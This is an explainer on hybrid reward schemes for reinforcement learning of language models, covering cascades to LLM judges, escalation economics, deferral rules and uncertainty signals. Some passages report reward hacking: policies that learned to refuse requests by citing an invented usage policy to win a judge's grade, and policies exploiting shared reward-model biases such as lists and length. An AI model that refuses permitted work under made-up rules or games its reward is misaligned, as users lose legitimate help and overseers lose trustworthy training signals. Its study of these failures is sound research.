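# Combining a cheap reward model with an expensive judge in reinforcement learning

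## What are reward models and judges, and why combine them?

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. A short program can often check and score a sum or a piece of code, but nobody can write one that does this for a letter of condolence or a summary of a contract, so developers use another model to score those.

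Two kinds of model can evaluate answers during reinforcement learning. A *reward model* outputs a score or a preference without writing out any reasoning. A *judge* is a large language model that receives instructions on how to assess answers and usually reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Judges are usually more accurate than reward models, but they are slower and take more compute. A *hybrid reward* combines the two, and how much error is acceptable in its scores depends on how training uses them.

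### One training step

A step starts with a prompt. The policy writes a group of *K* answers to it, and the scorer gives answer *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The training algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer, which is its score minus the average score of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their advantages are 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second roughly unchanged. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the update multiplies the direction in weight space that would make an answer more likely by a number for how good that answer was. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the model it started as. The policy then answers the next batch of prompts with its new weights.

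This leave-one-out rule is called RLOO, and *Back to Basics* (2024) brought it to training on human preferences. The other answers give an unbiased estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt, so no separate model is needed to predict it. GRPO, a common alternative, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Before that division, the two rules differ only by a constant factor of *K*/(*K*−1). This is consistent with the advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, to expect only a modest difference.

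Under either rule, an error in one answer's score distorts the advantages of all the answers in the group. If the scorer gives the third answer one point too many, that answer's advantage rises by one point and the advantages of the other three each fall by a third of a point.

### Why only differences matter

A *pointwise* reward model takes a prompt *x* and one answer *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). A *pairwise* reward model takes the prompt and two answers and returns a number for the strength of preference for one over the other. Developers build both from an existing language model. In the usual pointwise design, a small added layer turns the language model's internal state at the end of the text into the score.

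The training data are mostly pairs of answers in which a person, or a judge, has marked the better one. To get from such pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and equal scores mean even odds. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one).

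The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Add ten points to every answer to a prompt and no predicted preference changes, so a raw score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. The advantage has the same property. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, rewrite it as an average of differences:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j)$$

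A pairwise reward model, which never assigns a score to a single answer, can therefore supply everything the update needs.

A constant added to the scores cancels only if it is added for every answer in the group, so a hybrid can go wrong when it mixes reward-model and judge scores in one group. If three answers have reward-model scores near 1 and a judge rescores the fourth as 7 on its own scale of 0 to 9, the fourth gets a very large advantage regardless of its quality. Xu and colleagues avoid this by having the judge compare pairs of answers and converting each verdict into a score difference that is large and positive for a win, large and negative for a loss, and zero for a tie.

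### How a judge works, and how to copy it

A judge needs no special training, only a prompt. Lambert reproduces a well-known one from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It asks the judge to compare two assistants' answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, and to ignore their order and length. The judge must explain its choice before giving it as A, B, or C for a tie, in a fixed format so that a few lines of code can find the letter. A pointwise judge works the same way but grades a single answer.

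A judge can label any number of answers, so developers can also train a small model to predict its verdicts on a large set of them. If the small model outputs the verdict without the reasoning, it is called a *distilled reward model*.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to copy the grades of a larger judge. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, set to high reasoning effort. It graded answers from 0 to 9 and produced about 164,000 training examples. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict only the grade. One pass over the data took around ten hours on eight GPUs, and one or two passes were enough. When a copy later scored a policy's answers, the team averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the copy gave each.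 This reduces the ties that are common with whole-number grades. If every answer in a group gets a 7, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

The copy takes less compute than the judge because it is smaller and processes the prompt and answer in one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the network, without generating any text. A judge generates its reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass. On the 2,985 answer pairs of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Xu and colleagues needed 107 seconds with a reward model alone and 1,113 seconds when DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged every pair. Their hosted judge handled 200 requests a minute, so judging every pair would take about 15 minutes at minimum. More hardware would narrow the gap but cost more money.

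### Where the cheap scorer goes wrong

A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 6,766 human preference pairs, and it picked the better answer 79% of the time on held-out pairs from the same collection. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the answers differ in subtle points of content and the style favors the worse one, it scored 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. More training data is not an easy fix, because a leading public reward model of the same size scored only 46.6%. DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained for the task, scored 78.9%.

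Reinforcement learning makes this weakness worse, because the policy learns from the scorer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained policies against copies of a judge that graded without reasoning. The copies' grades for these policies rose steadily, while the original judge's grades began to fall. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. The team also trained copies that wrote out their reasoning. Both kinds of copy agreed with the original judge about equally well on a fixed test set, but only policies trained against the reasoning copies went on to earn high grades from the original judge. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how a scorer will perform in training, and much of the evidence on hybrids is of this kind.

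The judge also makes mistakes, and a hybrid that copies it perfectly will reproduce them. The policies earned those high grades from gpt-oss-120b by learning to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Lambert adds that models built to write out their assessments tend to score below ordinary reward models on the standard tests, so the judge's advantage depends on which judge and which test are used.

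The judge's lead is also very uneven, which makes combining the two attractive. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the reward model and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored about the same on ordinary chat in RewardBench (95.8% and 95.5%), so using the judge there would not have improved accuracy. They were also close on safety questions in RM-Bench (91.2% and 92.0%), but on RM-Bench mathematics the reward model scored 59.5% and the judge 95.7%.

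### What a judge costs over a training run

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of judging computer-using agents, which are models that operate websites and apps. Its benchmark holds 1,019 recorded runs, each with a task, screenshots and a log of actions. The judge must decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Judging every run once cost $45 with GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost about $100 according to the paper's text and $86 according to its cost table. Both judges were right on just under 90% of the runs.

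A few cents per verdict is nothing for an evaluation. Training multiplies it. Sun and colleagues take a modest run of 200 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt. That makes 51,200 verdicts, which at May 2026 list prices come to:

| Judge | One pass over the benchmark | 51,200 verdicts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86–100 | about $4,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | about $2,300 |
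| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | about $68 |

OS-Shepherd-9B is a small model trained on verdicts from stronger judges. It writes a short thought before its verdict, so strictly speaking it is a small judge, not a reward model. On the benchmark's hardest cases, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Judging plain text is not much cheaper if the judge reasons at length. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the previous version, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A judgement that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would cost 5.6 cents, including 4 cents for the output, so 51,200 judgements would cost about $2,900. The longest runs by Liu and colleagues went to 1,200 updates on batches of 1,024, or at least 1.2 million scored answers, which would cost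 close to $70,000 to judge at the same rate. Comparing answers in pairs would cost even more. A group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, so the smaller run would need 384,000 judgements instead of 51,200.

A large laboratory could pay any of these sums once, but a project needs many runs, and the policy has to wait for its scores before each update. A laboratory that runs the judge on its own machines still has to pay for the hardware. For about 120 hours, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to serve the reasoning judges, even though none of the judges had more than 8 billion parameters.

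### Four ways to combine them

Language models were first combined in a *cascade*, which tries a cheap model first, to generate text. In *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a query goes to a cheap model, a small scoring model rates the reply, and a more expensive model takes over only if the rating falls below a threshold. *FrugalGPT* reported matching the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost.

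A system that produces rewards has more options than one that replies to users, because it can also correct or retrain the cheap reward model. Existing designs fall into four families, and each saves money only if sending fewer samples to the judge saves more than the extra components cost.

1. Escalate selected samples: the reward model scores everything, and the system sends (*escalates*) to the judge only those samples on which the reward model seems likely to be wrong.
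2. Recheck one side of the score: the judge looks again only at answers that the cheap scorer accepted, or only at those it rejected, to catch one kind of error.
3. Relabel at intervals: the reward model supplies all the scores, and from time to time the judge labels fresh answers from the policy and developers retrain the reward model on them, since the policy's answers drift away from what the reward model has seen.
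4. Correct the scores statistically: the judge labels a small random sample, and the average gap between its labels and the cheap scores gives an estimate of the error to remove from all the rest.

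## When does sending some samples to the judge pay?

A cascade changes only the scores of the samples it sends to the judge, so its gain depends on how much more accurate the judge is than the reward model on those samples. That difference can be much larger or smaller than the difference across all samples.

### Accuracy and cost

For example, a test set might have 400 pairs of answers, with a known better answer in each. The reward model picks the better answer in 320 pairs (80%) and the judge in 368 (92%). The system sends 100 of the pairs to the judge, and on these the reward model is right 55 times and the judge 85 times. The system uses the reward model's choice for the other 300, and that choice is right 320 − 55 = 265 times. The system is therefore right on 265 + 85 = 350 pairs, or 87.5%.

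In general, let *a*_R and *a*_J be the accuracies of the reward model and the judge on all samples, *q* the escalation rate, and *e*_R and *e*_J their accuracies on the escalated samples alone. Then

$$a_{\text{hybrid}} = a_R + q\,(e_J - e_R)$$

which here is 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.875. Under random routing the escalated samples are typical ones, so the judge's lead on them is on average its overall lead, and the accuracy is *a*_R + *q*(*a*_J − *a*_R). Plotted against the escalation rate, this is a straight line from the reward model's accuracy to the judge's. At 25% it stands at 83%.

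The *recovery fraction* is the share of the gap between the two scorers that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{hybrid}} - a_R}{a_J - a_R} = q \cdot \frac{e_J - e_R}{a_J - a_R}$$

In the example, escalation gains 7.5 points of the judge's 12-point overall lead, or 62.5%. Random routing would gain 25%, the same as the escalation rate. Selection gains 2.5 times as much because the judge's lead on the escalated pairs is 30 points, 2.5 times its overall lead.

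The measure comes from research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, where it is called performance gap recovered (*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, 2024). *RouteLLM* (2024) used it to test systems that choose between a weak and a strong chat model. One of them needed half as many GPT-4 calls as random routing to recover 50% of the gap. The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small, and it is meaningless when the judge does no better than the reward model, as on the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench.

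The reward model scores every sample and the judge only a share *q*, so with prices *c*_R and *c*_J per sample the bill is

$$\text{cost} = c_R + q\,c_J$$

If a judge call costs 100 times as much as a reward-model score, the hybrid costs 1 + 25 = 26 units per pair, against 100 for judging everything. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the break-even condition for two models: the share of samples that stay with the cheap one must exceed the price ratio *c*_R/*c*_J. A reward model at a hundredth of the judge's price must keep more than 1% of the samples, while a small reasoning judge at a third of the price must keep more than a third.

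*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines accuracy and cost in one number by dividing the recovery fraction by the share of the cost gap spent. The hybrid spends 25 of the 99 units between the two prices, so it scores about 2.5. Random routing scores just under 1.

Being cheaper than the judge is not enough, though, because the hybrid also makes more mistakes. Whether it pays depends on what a mistake is worth:

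| | Cost per pair | Errors per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1 | 20 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 12.5 |
| Judge alone | 100 | 8 |

Moving from the reward model to the hybrid costs 25 units per pair and avoids 0.075 errors, or about 330 units per error avoided. Moving from the hybrid to the judge costs another 74 units and avoids only 0.045 errors, or about 1,640 units per error avoided. So the hybrid is the best of the three if avoiding an error is worth between roughly 3 and 16 judge calls. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) priced errors in this way for models answering hard mathematics questions, and found that a large model alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than ten cents. The value of avoiding a scoring error in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the policy learns from the error.

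### Rescues, harms and shared mistakes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call it a *rescue* when the stronger model corrects a mistake and a *harm* when it overturns a right answer. If both models are right or both are wrong, the call changes nothing. The accuracies in the example fit the following breakdown, among others:

| | 100 escalated pairs | 300 kept pairs | All 400 |
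|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 258 | 308 |
| Only the judge right (rescue) | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Only the reward model right (harm) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Sixty of the 100 judge calls change nothing, and five replace a correct result with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of calls, a system maximizes expected accuracy by escalating the samples with the largest probability of rescue minus probability of harm. Expected accuracy is the reward model's accuracy plus the sum of these differences over the escalated samples, divided by the total number of samples, so replacing an escalated sample with one that has a larger difference raises expected accuracy.

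A hybrid can be more accurate than its judge. If the system escalated exactly the 60 rescues, it would get 380 pairs right, or 95%, with only 15% of the calls, because it would keep the 12 right verdicts that the judge would have overturned. No real system can pick out the rescues so cleanly, but a hybrid still beats the judge whenever the reward model is more accurate than the judge on the samples it keeps. In the example, the reward model is less accurate on those samples, getting 265 of the 300 kept pairs right where the judge would get 283. Elbakoury and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which two models are each right half the time, independently of each other. A checker that always detected when the first was wrong would raise their combined accuracy to 75%.

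Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose all 32 of the judge's mistakes fall among the 100 escalated pairs. The judge is still 92% accurate overall, and the system finds the reward model's errors just as well, but the judge now gets only 68 of the escalated pairs right. The hybrid's accuracy drops to 83.25% and its recovery falls from 62.5% to 27%, compared with 25% for random routing at the same cost.

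Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this effect. It uses the AUROC of a confidence score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the score carries no information. Averaged over all escalation rates, a cascade's gain over the random line is

$$a_R(1-a_R)\left(\text{AUROC}_R - \tfrac12\right) - a_J(1-a_J)\left(\text{AUROC}_J - \tfrac12\right)$$

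AUROC_R measures how well the reward model's confidence predicts whether the reward model is right, and AUROC_J measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the judge is right. If the reward model is 80% accurate, the judge is 92% accurate and AUROC_R is 0.8, the average gain is 4.8 points when confidence doesn't predict whether the judge is right. If AUROC_J is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.6 points. A developer who reports only that the reward model makes more errors at low confidence has therefore not measured AUROC_J, which is also needed to calculate the gain.

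Shared difficulty also limits longer cascades. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and code. Allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score was very good and reflected only the current model's correctness. The gains did not last when the score also reflected difficulty common to all the models.

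The overlap between scorers' errors can be severe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports on Jev, a fast decision model used as a cheap judge. On Jev's most confident mistakes, about 96% of the verdicts from large language models repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. As *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points out, a fallback can correct Jev's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. You can check for this overlap inexpensively before building anything by running both scorers on a few hundred labelled samples and filling in the four cells of the table above.

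The most accurate cheap scorer is not always the best choice. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than Llama 3.3 70B but made a better first stage because it was better at checking its own answers.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Statisticians worked on a simpler version of this problem long before language models: when should a classifier decline to answer? *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits the standard cost-based treatment to Chow, in 1970. An error costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount *d*, smaller than one half. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so it should decline when

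$$p \le 1 - d$$

This is *Chow's rule*. At *d* = 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) note in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that it makes no difference whether this probability is 88% or 96%. The system therefore only has to determine which side of the threshold a sample is on.

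In a cascade, declining means calling the judge, and *d* is the loss from a judge call divided by the loss from an error. If one error is as bad as five judge calls, *d* is 0.2. Under Chow's rule, the system would then send the judge every verdict with a confidence of 80% or less.

That would be right if the judge never made mistakes. Research on *learning to defer* drops this assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider a classifier that can pass a case to a fallible expert. If asking is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the classifier is no more likely to be right than the expert. Later work, such as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), allows for a fixed charge for each use of the expert on top of the cost of the expert's errors. For cascades, Jitkrittum, Gupta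 and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to escalate sample *x* if

$$P(\text{judge right} \mid x) - P(\text{reward model right} \mid x) > d$$

The left side is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm, since the cases that the reward model and the judge both get right cancel out. If *d* = 0.2 and the judge is right 92% of the time on every kind of sample, the system should send it the samples on which the reward model's confidence is below 72%. If the judge is right only 60% of the time on some kind of sample, the threshold for that kind falls to 40%. Calibrated confidence in a choice between two answers is never below 50%, so none of those samples should go to the judge.

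Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. The expert is always right on the larger group. A classifier trained alone fits neither group well, while one trained with the deferral rule can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their method adds a "defer" output to the classifier, and the training loss favors that output on examples that the expert gets right. Xu and colleagues instead trained their reward model on human preferences and added the judge afterwards. It is an open question whether a reward model would gain from specializing in what its judge is bad at.

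### When a confidence threshold is enough

The best rule depends on the judge's chance of being right on each sample, which the system has to estimate without calling the judge. The simplest cascades skip this estimate and send the judge the samples on which the reward model is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that, if the confidence is accurate, this matches the best rule whatever share of samples is sent, provided the judge's lead in accuracy over the reward model grows as the reward model's chance of being right falls. This condition holds if the judge is equally accurate on all samples, even if it is far from perfect.

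A confidence threshold fails if the judge improves least on the reward model where the reward model is least confident. Suppose two answers are nearly equal in quality, so the reward model has a 55% chance of ranking them correctly and the judge has a 57% chance. On another pair, the chances are 70% and 97%. The threshold sends the first pair to the judge before the second, although the judge adds only 2 percentage points of accuracy on the first and 27 on the second.

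Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three such situations, all with image classifiers. In the first, the second model was a specialist, trained on all the dog pictures in a large collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. A confidence threshold sent it pictures of other things, which it classified less accurately than the first model did. Judges can be specialists too. DeepSeek-R1 had a large lead on RM-Bench mathematics but almost none on safety, so sending it an uncertain safety question would usually waste the call.

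The second situation was label noise. The team gave the training images of some classes random labels, so both models could only guess on them. The first model's confidence on these images was low, so the threshold sent them to the judge even though no model could do better. Preference data contain many pairs on which people disagree. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which a better judge cannot remove, unlike *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between rejecting an input because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. A classifier that can only abstain has reason to do so in both cases, but a cascade should escalate only if the judge is likely to be more accurate.

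The third was a shift between the training and test data. Both models trained on data in which some classes had 500 images and others 50, but the test set had the same number of images for every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor predictor of where the larger model would help. Reinforcement learning also shifts the data, because the policy's answers change as it trains.

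The team addressed all three cases by learning the escalation rule. They ran both models on held-out labelled images and recorded 1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the first model's output probabilities, so the rule could be applied without calling the second model. Learned rules beat the confidence threshold in these three cases and gained little elsewhere. They can also overfit; in one of the dog experiments, a network with hidden layers of just 64 and 16 units did well on its training images but not on new ones. A reward model gives such a network less information than an image classifier does, because it outputs a single score rather than a probability for every class.

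Better confidence estimates do not automatically help either. A confidence score is *calibrated* if verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every request. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which requests to escalate. To reach 98% accuracy with a second model that is right 99% of the time, the system would have to escalate 89% of requests at random. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *RLCascadeRouter* that the estimate with the smaller error can lead to the worse decision. If a call is barely worth making, slightly underestimating its value cancels the call, while greatly overestimating it still leads the system to make the call.

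### Calls saved and time saved

The total of 26 units assumes that every judge call takes the same amount of compute. But a reasoning judge tends to write more about hard samples, which are the ones a good cascade sends it. On RewardBench, Xu and colleagues needed 540 seconds when they escalated the 24.1% of pairs with the most uncertain scores, and 361 seconds when they escalated the same number at random. Judging the uncertain pairs took 43% of the extra time that judging every pair would add. The effect was weaker on RM-Bench, where 26.7% of the pairs took 33% of the extra time. A few unusually slow calls may have inflated the 540 seconds, because escalating 42.5% of pairs instead of 24.1% added only 69 seconds.

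Longer verdicts also cost more. If each escalated verdict in the example cost 1.8 times the average, roughly the ratio in the RewardBench timings, the hybrid would cost 46 units instead of 26. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate a more extreme case, with a price ratio of 25. Sending 2% of requests to the expensive model cuts the bill about 17-fold if all requests are equally long, but only 1.5-fold if those 2% are a hundred times as long as the rest.

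Training adds a further delay, because the system cannot compute a group's advantages until the last verdict has arrived. Xu and colleagues trained with groups of four answers, which form six pairs, and at one threshold they escalated 9.0% of the pairs. If escalations are independent, the share of groups with at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^6 \approx 0.43$$

So 9% of the calls delay 43% of the groups. This figure roughly assumes that comparisons are escalated independently, but an unfamiliar prompt probably makes all six uncertain at once. The share of groups that wait would be only 9% if every affected group had all six comparisons escalated, and 54% if each had only one.

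Larger groups make this much worse. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so at the same escalation rate practically every group would wait for the judge. To keep the share of groups that wait at 43%, the system would have to escalate fewer than 0.5% of pairs. Each update also uses many groups. Even with groups of four, a batch of 16 prompts contains 96 pairs, and the chance that none of them needs the judge is about 1 in 8,500. Nearly every update therefore takes at least as long as one judge call. Escalating fewer pairs still saves money and shortens the queue at the judge, but an update that escalates any pairs must wait for the slowest verdict. Developers can hide some of the wait by having the policy write its next answers in the meantime, although those answers come from weights one update out of date.

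## How can the system tell which samples the cheap model will get wrong?

A cascade chooses which samples to escalate to the judge using a *signal*, a number it can compute without the judge and that should be high where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The available signals measure different things, and most miss some kind of error that matters in reinforcement learning.

### Score margin and label probability

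One signal is the *margin*, the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers. It takes no extra computation, because the model has already scored both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.2 means the higher-scoring answer has a 55% chance of being preferred, and a margin of 3 means it has a 95% chance. This *label probability* depends only on the margin and rises with it, so sending the judge the pairs with the smallest margins selects the same pairs as sending it those with probabilities nearest 50%.

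Some scorers output more than one number per answer. The distilled reward models that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained, for example, give a probability for each grade from 0 to 9. An answer with half its probability on 5 and half on 9 has the same average grade as one with all its probability on 7, but the grade is much less certain.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar measure of spread from a reward model that learns from numerical rewards. For each answer, the model predicts a series of quantiles, such as the values that the true reward should fall below 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method then uses held-out data to set how wide an interval must be to contain the true reward at a chosen rate. A wide interval marks an unreliable score, and the method gives such scores less influence on the policy update instead of calling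 a judge. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if new answers resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as the policy changes.

The margin has a similar weakness. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) explains that an ordinary output layer bases its confidence on distance from the *decision boundary*, where the options tie, and not on distance from the training data. A pair unlike the training data can therefore land far from the boundary and get a large margin. A system that sends only small-margin pairs to the judge will miss confident errors, including those on high-scoring answers.

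### Two kinds of uncertainty

A small margin can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the policy writes two letters of condolence, one formal and one warm, and readers split evenly between them. The uncertainty is aleatoric because the right label probability is 50%, and more training data would only confirm it. Now suppose a reward model trained on everyday chat compares two programs in a language that its training data hardly cover, and one of the programs crashes. This uncertainty is epistemic because there is a clear right answer, which a model with more relevant training data would find.

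Only the programs are worth a judge call. A good judge would declare the letters a tie, which changes almost nothing because the margin was already close to zero. A judge that picks a winner anyway does harm. Xu and colleagues convert a judge's win into a score difference of 2, so a near-tie would become a strong preference based on the judge's taste. But epistemic uncertainty alone doesn't justify a judge call, because the call is also wasted if the judge can't read the programming language either.

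To separate the two kinds, imagine several reward models that fit the training data equally well. Model *k* gives the first answer a probability *p*ₖ of winning, and the average over the models is p̄. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out the standard decomposition, which for a choice between two answers becomes

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_k\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

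With two such models, the examples might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Average | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two programs | 5% | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The average is 50% in both rows, so the average label probability cannot distinguish them.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a reward model with 417 million parameters to choose which 4,096 of about 93,000 summary comparisons it would be trained on. Choosing the pairs for which the model predicted a preference probability nearest 50% worked no better than choosing at random, even though its probabilities were well calibrated. They suggest this is probably because people disagree about many of the chosen pairs. The experiment tested the choice of training labels, but near-ties would waste judge calls in the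 same way.

### Disagreement between scorers

A system can also run a second cheap scorer and send the pairs on which the two disagree to the expensive judge. This doubles the compute used for cheap scoring. If one answer really is better, a disagreement means that exactly one scorer is wrong. The system therefore catches every error that only one scorer makes, but it misses the errors they share.

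Suppose two scorers are each right on 80 of 100 pairs, and the system escalates the pairs on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 pairs and they disagree on 32, so the system catches 16 of the first scorer's 20 errors. If both are wrong on 12 pairs, they disagree on only 16, and the system catches 8 of the 20.

An *ensemble* extends the idea to several reward models and uses the standard deviation of their outputs as the signal. Running five full models takes five times as much compute as running one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two designs that need less. In one, the members share a single language model and each has its own output layer. In the other, each member also has a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model. Training only the adapters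 worked poorly because the shared model had not been trained to predict rewards, so the final method first fine-tunes it on part of the preference data.

The standard deviation of an ensemble's scores can be misleading when its members are pointwise reward models. Predicted preferences depend only on score differences, so adding any function *s*(*x*) of the prompt alone to every score leaves them unchanged, and preference data cannot determine *s*(*x*). For example, if one member scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, they agree completely about the pair, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 7. Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty of a pointwise score is ill-defined under this kind of training. A large spread could mean real doubt, or only that the members have different values of *s*(*x*).

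This makes some published figures hard to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the scores from ten output layers, which shared one frozen language model and were trained on the same data, had variances from 3 to 14 on RewardBench. Any part of that variance due to different offsets has no bearing on which answer is better.

There are several ways around the problem:

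- Measure the spread of the margins instead of the scores. In the example, both margins are 1 and the spread is zero.
- Centre the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which would pull both members in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5.
- Use a pairwise reward model, as Xu and colleagues do. Its output is the margin itself, so adding a prompt-only term would change its predicted preferences, and the training data would count against the change.

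A pointwise model that learns from numerical ratings does not have the problem, because the ratings fix the scale.

### Why ensembles share errors

Even a correctly measured spread can be a poor guide to errors. Gleave and Irving built their ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model, each with a new random output layer and its own random selection of the preference data. They trained a separate model on all the human comparisons and treated its label probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared each ensemble's spread on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the spread ordered the errors perfectly.

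They suspected that the ensemble members were similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively little preference data because it reuses what that model has already learned, so the members have to stay close to it and therefore to one another.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when one reward model picked the best of many answers, others from the same pretraining run scored its choice much higher than those from different runs did. On two of the three tasks, two reward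 models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

Varying the pretraining makes an ensemble more diverse, but when the team trained policies against ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models, all five members still rewarded the same tricks. A chat policy came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. A summarizing policy doubled the length of its summaries. The members had learned from the same preferences, and they extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike those in the data.

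Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that every ensemble member scores highly. The members therefore agree on the answers that most need checking, and a cascade that relies on disagreement can miss them. A second scorer with a different base model and different preference data should do better than extra output layers on one model, though it may still share some errors.

### Swapping the answers

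A pairwise reward model takes both answers in one input, so its preference can depend on which comes first. Checking for this requires one more forward pass, with the answers swapped. If the first-listed answer wins both times, the preference depends on position, and the system can escalate the pair to the expensive judge. The check never flags a pointwise model's errors, because a pointwise model scores each answer separately.

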